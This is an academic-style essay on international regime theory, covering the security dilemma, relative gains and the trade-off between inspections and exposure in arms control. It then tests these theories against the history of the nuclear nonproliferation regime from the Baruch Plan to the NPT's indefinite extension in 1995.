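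Stein also doubted that repetition would often rescue states from the prisoner's dilemma without an agreement. He argued that because states can disappear, their leaders must regard international politics as a game that will end. This overstates the problem. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to comply in that round, or therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first. But if the end is only possible, it lowers d instead. Stein's other reason is stronger. He argued that the stakes are usually so high that fear of exploitation leads states to cheat.

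### Jervis on security

In 1982, Jervis gave several reasons why states would find it harder to form regimes for security than for trade. Security is often competitive, because one state's military advantage is another's disadvantage. Defensive preparations can also look like preparations for attack. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy also threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe, a problem Jervis called the security dilemma.

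Governments also have trouble judging how much security they have or need. Unlike a trade ministry, which can count exports every month, a defence ministry may discover that its forces were inadequate only when somebody attacks. Finally, security problems are "unforgiving", because a small mistake can have very large consequences. A country that loses money by trusting the wrong trading partner can retaliate the following year, but it may not get another chance if it trusts the wrong military rival.

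He set four conditions for a security regime:

1. The great powers must want a more regulated system, which means being reasonably satisfied with the existing order.
2. Each must believe that the others also value mutual security and cooperation.
3. None of them may believe that expansion is the best route to security.
4. They must all see war, and the pursuit of security by each state alone, as costly.

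Nuclear weapons make the cost of war obvious, but they do much less to convince a government that its rival is satisfied.

Jervis found one clear success, the Concert of Europe. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, the European great powers consulted regularly, moderated their demands and generally avoided exploiting one another's temporary weakness, because they expected the same restraint in return. Jervis thought the arrangement worked best until 1823 and survived in a weaker form until the Crimean War of the 1850s. For example, when the Greeks revolted against Ottoman rule in 1821, Tsar Alexander I held back from war despite Russian sympathy for fellow Orthodox Christians. Austria's chancellor, Metternich, was a less convincing example of restraint. The historian Paul Schroeder thought he generally used the Concert to serve Austrian interests.

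Later scholars have questioned even this success. According to the political scientist Dan Lindley, Matthew Rendall attributed Russian diplomacy during the Greek revolt to the balance of power, although he accepted that the great powers were content with the existing order. Korina Kagan found so much ordinary power politics in the same case that she rejected the Concert as a model of an effective security regime.

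The Concert is also a narrow basis for a general theory. Jervis later argued that concerts occur only after a major war against a state that threatened to dominate the others, since such a war makes cooperation look more attractive. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, objects that Jervis took his definition directly from the nineteenth-century case. That definition would seem to rule out building a concert to prevent a great-power war, which is why a modern government would want one. Jervis's expectation that security regimes would be rare therefore depends more on his reasoning than on the number of cases he found. Others apply the term more broadly, and *Integrating theories of international regimes* lists the nonproliferation regime as a security regime alongside regimes for trade, the environment and human rights.

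### What "unforgiving" means

The condition d ≥ 0.5 does not contain S, the payoff for being cheated, because a state that is certain its rival will comply as long as the state itself does never expects to receive S. The size of S matters a great deal once the state is unsure what kind of rival it faces.

Let d be 0.8, and suppose the rival is either a conditional cooperator, which complies until cheated, or a state that always cheats. The first state can either comply until it is cheated or cheat from the start. Against a conditional cooperator, complying is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 and cheating is worth 5 + 4 = 9. Against a rival that always cheats, complying is worth S + 4, from S in the first round and 1 in every later round, and cheating is worth 5.

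With S = 0, the state risks losing 1 for a chance of gaining 6, so it should comply if it thinks the probability that the rival is a conditional cooperator is at least 1/7, or about 14%. With S = −20, it risks losing 21 for the same possible gain, so the probability must be at least 21/27, or about 78%. The temptation to cheat and the rewards of cooperation are the same in both cases.

Slow detection makes the problem worse, because the other side may cheat several times before the state responds. The table shows how confident a state must be if both sides detect cheating at the same speed.

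| Payoff for being cheated | Cheating seen after one round | Cheating seen after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 14% | 91% |
| S = −20 | 78% | More than 99% |

These calculations fit Jervis's 1978 argument that fear of exploitation is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis contrasted Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could tolerate minor wars and revolutions on the Continent and respond once an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours, so if it waited that long, it might have been too late to respond.

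Leaders may also disagree about how large the loss would be. Opponents of rushing to develop the American hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters expected a catastrophe if the Soviets built it first. Nuclear weapons can also make cheating less dangerous. If both superpowers can retaliate after any attack, a few hidden missiles change little. But a country without nuclear weapons is in much more danger if its neighbour secretly builds some.

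The numbers in the example are invented, so they show how the required confidence changes, not how much confidence any real government needs. The example also doesn't let the state test its rival with a small, reversible step, or explain where the payoffs come from. Jervis, in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, later criticised this line of research for taking states' preferences as given and paying too little attention to how issues are posed. A new leader who no longer sees the rival as an enemy may turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, but the model cannot predict when that will happen.

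### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco objected in 1988 that the functional theory misjudged what states want. He argued that a state may refuse an agreement that benefits it if its partner would gain more and could later use the difference against it. He expressed the state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state cares about the gap.

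If an agreement gives one state 3 and its partner 5, and each would get 1 without it, the first state gains 2 in absolute terms. But with k = 1 it values the agreement at 3 − 2 = 1, the same as no agreement, and with a higher k it refuses. Concern about gaps also makes an equal agreement harder to keep. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, k = 1 raises the value of cheating a cooperator from 5 to 10, because the cheater also counts its lead of 5 as a gain. The minimum d then rises from 0.5 to 7/9, or about 0.78.

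In the 1990s, Mearsheimer made a broader attack on the belief, then common among Western policymakers, that international institutions are an important means of promoting peace. He argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect, and that worries about relative gains and cheating limit what states can achieve through them.

One reply is that not every pair of states can be in a pure contest once there are more than two, so at least some of them have a basis for cooperation. Stein had already pointed this out in *Coordination and collaboration*. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that two states that cooperate may both gain on everyone else, which makes the gap between them less important. Robert Powell argued in the same year that states worry about gaps when a rival's advantage could let it use force successfully. If the losses from war would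 outweigh the gains, states can accept a smaller share.

These replies weaken the objection most for trade among many countries and least for a rivalry between two hostile military powers. Grieco accepted that k varies and is lower between allies, and that partners can offer compensation to even out their gains. The NPT's promise of civilian nuclear technology could be understood partly as such compensation. The formula is less helpful for explaining events after they happen, because a scholar without a separate measure of k can explain any refusal to cooperate by saying that k was high.

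### When inspections are dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom solve the problem of cheating by letting inspectors in, because inspections also reveal things an enemy could use in a war. Rivals could often reach the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limits, and the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016.

In their model, two states bargain repeatedly over a disputed prize. One can build new weapons, and the other can watch it, attack it or build weapons of its own in response. The state that might arm decides whether to admit inspectors. If it remains closed, its rival has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. In simplified notation, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

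d × [q + m(1 − q)] × B ≥ d × q × G − c.

Here q is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and m is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. B is the two states' total benefit from an agreement, G is how much better the cheater would do with the new weapons than under punishment, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheater stands to lose, and the right is its temptation to cheat. If the prize is worth 1 in each round, with d = 0.9, B = 1, G = 6 and c = 0.1, the rival must detect about 43% of attempts when q is 10%, and about 75% when q is 15%. A country with an advanced nuclear industry therefore needs closer monitoring than one that would have to start from nothing.

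Inspections can raise the chance of detecting cheating, but what inspectors learn must not make attacking or outarming the inspected state more attractive than keeping the agreement. Monitoring therefore has a minimum set by the need to detect cheating and a maximum set by the danger of exposure. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger, the two states would always reach an agreement, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly.

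Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived and to the agency that had both hidden the weapons programmes and protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

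The Iraq case supports the trade-off but fits the model imperfectly. Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know all the relevant costs and dangers, but they also report that senior American officials were largely unaware of Iraq's fear for the regime's survival and took its resistance as a sign of guilt. Their claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off is also hard to establish, since Iraq planned to resume the programmes after sanctions ended and Washington wanted Saddam gone.

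The agreements of the 1920s and 1930s are better evidence of which weapons states will agree to limit. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see in the shipyards. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because France might learn that British military stocks had run low and stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

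States can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their 1987 ban on a class of ground-launched missiles, American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept these on their own territory. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. The Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

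The three settings Coe and Vaynman study (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important but doesn't show how often the trade-off prevented agreements elsewhere. The model also assumes that monitoring costs nothing to run, that it never produces false alarms and that a state either arms or does not. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

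Other omissions matter more for regime theory. States in the model keep an agreement only because breaking it would leave them worse off, so the model cannot show whether norms also influence them. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out domestic politics. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network, that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Finally, the basic model has no neutral inspector like the IAEA. Coe and Vaynman accept that such a body could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state has complied, provided both sides trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret.

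### How technology changes the trade-off

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, asked why this problem is worse for some weapons than for others. Almost all military technology is dual-use to some degree, with civilian uses as well as military ones, so dual use alone cannot explain the difference. They separated two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely it is used across the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might discover.

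They identified 24 weapons technologies and divided some of them into periods, which gave them 29 cases.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Few obstacles from technology |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements with limited inspections or none |
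| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Satellites moved into the dead zone as the technology developed. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence was fairly confident that it could recognise one that carried a nuclear weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not prove that the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites, and the Reagan administration considered the risk of disclosure unacceptable.

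For long-range missiles, the change went the other way. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already located the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but could not tell military rockets from space rockets, which used the same boosters and facilities. Telling them apart became easier when the Soviets put their missiles in underground silos. Better surveillance and the move to silos probably both helped, and their effects are hard to separate in a single case.

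Vaynman and Volpe study the effect of technology with everything else held equal, so their theory cannot predict whether two governments will want an agreement. They also reduce each feature to high or low, which requires judgement when a technology has mixed characteristics. Some of their cases provide little evidence for or against the theory. States had other reasons not to limit hypersonic missiles, for example, and victors imposed several of the other limits on defeated countries. The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems, as the theory predicts. They expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too.

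Nuclear technology is a more favourable case. Its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, and an American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of a plutonium programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But countries use nuclear technology for few purposes and usually keep it apart from other industries and military units, so an inspector at a power reactor learns almost nothing about tanks or air defences. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no military concerns beyond the civilian nuclear programme. They also thought that Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

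This applies mainly to the production of nuclear material. The material is turned into a weapon in smaller facilities, possibly on military bases, where inspectors could learn much more. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The agreement provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not for routine monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Iran could reasonably fear that visits to those bases would help the United States choose targets for an attack.

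## Historical case study: how the nonproliferation regime formed and lasted

Between 1946 and 1978, states went from having no common rules on nuclear weapons to having a treaty, an inspectorate and guidelines for exporters. The order in which these appeared helps test theories of how regimes form. If a dominant state creates regimes, the rules should have been easiest to agree when the United States was furthest ahead. If states build regimes to serve interests they already have, governments should have known what they wanted from the rules before negotiating them. If learning matters, new rules should have followed events that changed leaders' minds.

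### The Baruch Plan and the IAEA

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could contribute directly to a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would dispose of its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and then set up controls. At the end of the year, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan went no further.

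The United States was then the only nuclear-armed state and had by far the largest economy, but this dominance was not enough to create a regime. The dispute over the order of steps resembles the problem Jervis described. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way to check what the Soviets were building. The United States dominated its allies but never the Soviet Union, which nuclear rules also had to bind.

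By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had also tested bombs, and President Eisenhower took a different approach, proposing in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that governments share civilian nuclear technology through an international agency. In February 1956, delegates from twelve countries met in Washington to negotiate the statute of what became the IAEA. Shortly before the meeting, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, told officials that the priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" weapons programmes in other countries, as the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich recounts in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). The word "proliferation" appears only once in the hundreds of pages of records from that year's conference on the statute, in a warning about paperwork.

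The United States had considerable leverage in this period. Smith notes that it first ran safeguards itself under bilateral agreements, then transferred them to the IAEA after the agency had established inspection procedures in 1960. He also describes how France tried to buy Canadian uranium without restrictions on its use in 1956 and again in 1965. The United States objected both times, and both sales fell through. But France had its own uranium and more from former colonies, and it tested a bomb in 1960. Meanwhile, the United States spread reactors and training to dozens of countries through Atoms for Peace. A state using its dominance mainly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would probably have been less generous.

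### Negotiating the NPT

Ireland began pressing for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea. The United States and the Soviet Union then spent years disagreeing about West Germany. Washington was considering a fleet of ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. Moscow saw this Multilateral Force as a way for West Germans to get access to nuclear weapons.

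*The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), a secret Soviet record, shows how the Soviet and American governments narrowed their differences. That September, the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that some countries were already "in their seventh month of nuclear pregnancy". Rusk had not yet discussed his ideas with America's allies and asked Gromyko to keep them confidential. He also asked that the official record omit the remark that NATO and the United States had their own reasons for never letting West Germany operate nuclear weapons. Gromyko suggested that the nuclear powers might work out a text among themselves before informing the eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva.

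This is one side's account, written for Soviet leaders, so it may flatter Gromyko. But it broadly fits what happened next. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts to the committee. A Brazilian diplomat who took part later said he thought there had been no negotiations in the committee.

Other states still won changes to the treaty. Both superpowers wanted it to last indefinitely but settled for an initial 25 years after governments including Switzerland's refused to commit themselves permanently. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation by the historian Jonathan Hunt, concludes that Soviet-American cooperation was necessary for the treaty but not sufficient. Hunt argues that the need for international consensus, together with parallel talks on a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, let states without nuclear weapons write some of their preferences into the text. The Soviet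 Union could not rely on all its own allies. According to the Wilson Center, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin met Romania's leaders twice in 1967 and 1968 to reassure them about the treaty, but Romania still refused to join the rest of the Warsaw Pact in a communiqué on it. In June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

### India's test and the exporters

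India's test in May 1974 showed that a fairly poor country could make a nuclear explosive with technology it had imported for civilian purposes. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed that the main nuclear exporters coordinate their rules, and his officials consulted Moscow that autumn. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975. By 1977 the group had grown to fifteen and agreed on guidelines, which it published the following year.

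The United States was losing its commercial advantage. For years it had supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that non-communist countries bought for their reactors. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders because its plants were fully booked, while European governments were building plants of their own. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors and the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium, despite American objections. The United States therefore needed its competitors' agreement to control nuclear exports.

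The United States got only part of what it wanted. In 1978 Congress required most buyers of American nuclear fuel and reactors to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, but the other suppliers did not adopt this condition as a group. The suppliers stopped meeting after 1978 and began again only in 1991, when inspectors were uncovering Iraq's secret weapons programme. They adopted the condition in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had also collapsed, so a theory based on American power and one based on learning can both explain the change.

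### Smith's case against hegemonic stability theory

Hegemonic stability theory grew out of work on the world economy. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the depression of the 1930s was so severe partly because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Later scholars developed this argument into two versions of a general theory of regimes. In one, the dominant state provides benefits that everybody shares because it gains enough from them itself to make this worthwhile. In the other, it forces weaker states to contribute. In both versions, a regime's strength depends on that state's dominance.

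Smith concluded in 1987 that power could explain neither how the nonproliferation regime formed nor how it lasted. The table compares the American position with the results up to that time.

| Period | American position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Only nuclear-armed state | No agreement |
| 1953–1960 | Main Western supplier of nuclear technology, with a nuclear-armed rival | An agency with limited inspections |
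| 1965–1970 | Still the main Western supplier, with the Soviet Union catching up militarily | The NPT |
| 1974–1978 | Losing its share of the nuclear market | Tighter export rules |

The rules grew stronger as American dominance declined, so the theory is wrong about the direction of change as well as the timing. The lag Keohane noted between changes in power and changes in regimes could explain why the nuclear rules survived the 1970s, but it is a much less convincing explanation of why states added to them.

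The theory's supporters have a better reply, which is that market share alone is a poor measure of dominance. In *Power and Interdependence*, Keohane and the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished a state's overall power from its power in a particular area. The United States lost much of its share of the nuclear market, but it remained the main military protector of West Germany, Japan and South Korea. In 1975 it threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts unless South Korea ratified the NPT. Smith recognised that scholars still disagreed over whether the United States was a hegemon. But if supporters can switch from market share to military protection whenever market share contradicts the theory, they can make the theory fit almost any history.

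### His case against the functional theory

The functional theory fits the later history better. Inspections and common export guidelines supply the kind of information and assurance Keohane had in mind, which helps explain why states keep the rules.

The theory has more trouble explaining why states wanted the rules. It assumes that governments know their interests and see a joint gain that a regime would make easier to achieve. American leaders in the 1950s and early 1960s had no settled view of their interests. They tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while placing some of them with NATO allies and considering the Multilateral Force. In November 1964, a month after China's first test, Rusk told colleagues that he could imagine situations in which it might be desirable for India or Japan to have nuclear weapons. Less than two years later, he was urging Gromyko to agree on a treaty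 that would prevent this.

Self-interest is also a weak explanation for why some states gave up the option of building a bomb, because a government could gain from other states' restraint while keeping its own option open, as India did. Smith adds that Keohane acknowledged that states can cooperate without negotiating, but studied only cooperation reached through bargaining. This focus leaves out governments that had decided against nuclear weapons before anyone offered them a treaty.

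Most of these governments probably saw an interest in a world with few nuclear-armed states, and a follower of Keohane could say that this is why they joined. But that explanation is circular if a researcher's only evidence of the interest is the decision to join.

### Learning as a separate cause

Smith's remedy was to treat knowledge and learning as a cause in their own right, not just a supplement to power and interest. He notes that Keohane knew they might matter but gave them little attention. In Smith's view, leaders may come to want a regime because they have changed their minds about what causes danger, even if their state is as strong as before.

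Smith drew on the political scientist Ernst Haas, who distinguished between two ways of linking issues. Governments may link issues merely to gain bargaining leverage, for example by offering reactors in exchange for a signature. Such a link lasts only as long as the bargain is attractive. Governments may also link issues because they have learned that the issues are connected, for example that a reactor programme can produce plutonium for a bomb.

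The mid-1960s offer some evidence of such a change. President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. After China's test, President Johnson appointed a committee of outside experts under the former Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric. In January 1965, the committee urged a much greater effort to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Ogilvie-White (1996), in *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation?*, describes a broader shift "from awe to fear", as the belief that nuclear weapons provide security gave way to the insecurity that motivated the NPT.

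The Indian test is a weaker example than it looks. The exporters did act soon after it, when the balance of power had hardly changed, but experts had understood the basic danger for decades. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American study of March 1946 on which Baruch's plan was based, had already explained that peaceful and military nuclear development follow largely the same path. Governments did not discover this connection in 1974, but they learned how readily a developing country could act on it, and perhaps how little they could rely on a buyer's promise.

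To establish that learning had an independent effect, a historian would need documents showing that leaders changed their beliefs before they changed their policy, while power and circumstances stayed much the same. Rusk's statements are suggestive, but in 1966 he was also trying to persuade a rival to sign.

### Why so many states gave up the bomb

The treaty's large membership is surprising under the theory of international politics that Smith was arguing against. According to that theory, states must protect themselves, so they should copy their rivals' most effective weapons. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. The others accepted a treaty that allows five states to keep theirs. Hunt points out in *The Nuclear Club*, a later book on the negotiations, that the treaty also gave those five legitimacy under international law.

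Many states gave up little by joining, which explains much of the puzzle. Many had no realistic way to build a bomb. Others had reason to think that a bomb would make them less safe, because their neighbours might then build their own. Ogilvie-White attributes a version of this argument to the political scientist Zachary Davis, who thought that such states had a straightforward security interest in the regime. Allies of the United States could also rely on American protection instead of their own weapons. Japan, whose neighbour China had nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty, signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1976, after the Ford administration had reaffirmed that the United States would defend it against nuclear or conventional attack.

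A smaller group of states is harder to explain. Sweden had the expertise, lay close to the Soviet Union and belonged to no alliance, yet it ended its weapons work in the 1960s and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An informal expectation of Western help, the cost of a bomb programme and a long domestic debate in which opinion turned against nuclear weapons all contributed. Explanations based on power and interest leave the most room for learning to have mattered in cases like this one.

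The regime's inequality also needs explaining. A state that expects its neighbours to remain without nuclear weapons may reasonably accept that five distant powers keep theirs, at least for a fixed term. It is less obvious why it would agree to make the arrangement permanent.

### Superpower collusion

Coe and Vaynman (2015) offered an explanation based on power and interest that avoids some of hegemonic stability theory's problems. Scholars had usually seen the NPT either as a grand bargain, which most states joined because it benefited them, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Coe and Vaynman combine the two views. In their model, most states will go without nuclear weapons if others do, but the superpowers have to coerce the few that want them regardless.

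Suppose that the superpowers together gain 20 from keeping the nuclear club small and lose 3 for each state they coerce. If they had to coerce 15 states, they would lose 45, so the effort would not be worthwhile. If 12 of those states comply voluntarily, the loss falls to 9. These numbers are invented, but they show why the cartel depends on the bargain. The dependence is mutual, because willing states would reconsider if the others were free to arm.

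Neither superpower could stop the spread of nuclear weapons alone. If the United States pressured an ally while the Soviet Union courted it, Washington might lose the ally and still fail to stop it from building a bomb. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and pursued it at other states' expense.

Their evidence includes records of the NPT negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. Declassified cables and records of conversations cited in War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* support the general picture. They show the two governments sharing sensitive intelligence and meeting regularly to discuss nonproliferation. States without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion" at the time.

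Coe and Vaynman attribute the timing to the superpowers' experience with nuclear-armed allies. In the 1950s, each saw advantages in letting some friendly states acquire nuclear weapons. Then France became a more difficult member of NATO and China broke with the Soviet Union, and both superpowers became more willing to take on the burden of enforcement. This explanation is much closer to Smith's than it first appears, because the superpowers changed their beliefs about the consequences of an ally's bomb. That is learning in his sense, even though they acted out of self-interest.

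The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this account in Maddux and Macdonald. He argues that the Soviet Union was worried mainly about West Germany. He also thinks the main change was in military power. Once the Soviet Union could strike the United States directly, both sides needed to stabilise Europe, and sharing nuclear weapons with allies became too dangerous. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat had privately said the treaty was "directed against" West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. In line with this view, the Soviet Union refrained from criticising India's test in 1974.

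The Gromyko record supports Nuti on Soviet motives, since Gromyko kept raising the subject of West Germany. It also supports Coe and Vaynman on how the terms were negotiated, because the two ministers were plainly settling them between themselves. Nuti's point about military power is harder to assess because the Soviet arsenal was growing in the same few years as the trouble with France and China, so their effects are difficult to separate.

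### America's "strategies of inhibition"

Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths since 1945 to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. He considers this a third aim of American grand strategy, alongside containing communism and opening the world economy. Washington used legal tools such as treaties, coercive tools such as sanctions, and reassurance such as alliances. It applied them to friends and enemies alike to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action. The NPT was therefore one tool among many, and much of the restraint that scholars credit to the regime may have come from American policy.

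Gavin relies on extensive archival research and other historians' recent work. In a related study, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller use declassified documents and interviews to trace American policy towards Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. The United States failed to stop any of the three from building nuclear weapons, but then pressed them not to test the weapons or announce that they had them. Rabinowitz and Miller interpret this pressure as a continuation of nonproliferation policy by other means.

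The reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald accept much of this but doubt that the policy was so consistent. Nuti points out that the United States shared nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in the late 1950s, and that a congressional committee that visited bases in Europe in 1960 found American control over some of them dangerously weak. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Julia Macdonald argues that if civilian nuclear aid, weapons on allied soil and the Multilateral Force all count as inhibition, it is hard to say which policies would not. Roehrlich adds that the Johnson administration had a political reason to exaggerate the continuity. Its papers described opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons as the policy of every administration since the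 war, and left out Atoms for Peace.

The commitment may also be less permanent than Gavin's account suggests. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* describes a growing debate among American experts in 2026 over whether the United States should accept some allies acquiring nuclear weapons. If it did so while still powerful, Gavin's argument, which rests on lasting American interests, would need revising.

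Rebecca Davis Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) applies a similar idea to membership of the regime. She attributes the regime's growth largely to decades of American diplomacy, aid, security promises and pressure. Indonesia, one of her examples, showed little interest in the NPT for much of the 1970s. By 1978 its government wanted power reactors, which American policy and the new export rules had made difficult for countries outside the treaty to buy. Its research minister, B. J. Habibie, told parliament that ratification would help the country obtain nuclear technology.

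This evidence shows American influence on the decision itself, which market shares do not. It explains why Indonesia joined when it did, but does much less to explain why it had no weapons programme. Gibbons also revives part of hegemonic stability theory by measuring a state's power by the tools it used rather than by its market share.

### The extension of 1995

Smith wrote before the Soviet Union collapsed, so the 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely provides a new test. The United States, by then the only superpower, secured the indefinite term that the two superpowers together had failed to get in 1968.

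*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) attributes this success to the change in the distribution of power. During the Cold War, a reluctant state could threaten to move closer to the other bloc, and the United States often overlooked the nuclear ambitions of countries it needed against the Soviet Union. After 1991, neither protection remained. In the 1990s, 51 states joined the treaty, compared with 28 in the 1980s. According to the Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales, his country joined partly because a single dominant power had emerged and put strong pressure on Argentina.

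The United States had also begun to care more about proliferation. The Reagan administration's national security strategy, developed in 1986, mentioned the spread of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction three times, while the Bush administration's shorter 1991 strategy mentioned it 31 times. The United States sent 25 people to the 1985 NPT review and 58, led by Vice President Al Gore, to the 1995 review.

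In return for the extension, members received a stronger review process, a statement of principles that included a test ban and eventual disarmament, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Other scholars see this package as a real compromise. Craig and colleagues reply that its disarmament promises were neither binding nor enforceable. They also challenge the view, which they associate with Gibbons, that the United States supported nonproliferation because it believed the policy benefited the world. They ask why, if that were so, the United States did not accept firmer disarmament commitments, which would have made the regime more legitimate.

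Their account probably gives American pressure too much credit. By the end of the conference, more than 100 states had co-sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. Some did so under pressure, but many had lived with the treaty for two decades and did not want to risk losing it. Many of the states that joined in the 1990s were newly independent, and Argentina and Brazil had already agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. The functional theory explains this attachment to an existing regime well, although it could not have predicted how little the nuclear-weapon states would have to concede.

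Gibbons and the political scientist Stephen Herzog have since asked what happens to the regime when power is spread among several states. They argue that it has depended on wide membership, adaptation, enforcement and a sense of fairness, and that the first three were easier to maintain when one or two powers led. In 1976, the United States threatened to cut off aid to Taiwan over its nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union offered Taiwan no alternative. Today Russia and China can supply reactors to countries that refuse the stricter inspections Washington prefers. Gibbons and Herzog expect such competition to grow and weaken the regime. Fairness may not suffer, however, because smaller states gain influence when several powers want their support.

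### Which anomalies survive

Smith's objection to hegemonic stability theory holds for the period he studied. The United States could not create a regime in 1946, when it was most dominant, and the NPT needed Soviet cooperation. Coe and Vaynman restore power as a cause, but they mean the power of two states acting together rather than the dominance of one. The events of the 1990s fit hegemonic stability theory much better. American power may therefore explain how the regime expanded and became permanent better than it explains how the regime began.

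His objection to the functional theory is now weaker. The theory explains why members keep useful rules, and the collusion model adds the enforcement it lacked. But neither the theory nor the model explains, using fixed interests alone, why the superpowers came to see their allies' bombs as a danger. Learning is still the best candidate, though Nuti's explanation, based on military power, is a serious rival. The decisions of Sweden and a few other states capable of building bombs are also hard to explain unless beliefs within those countries changed.

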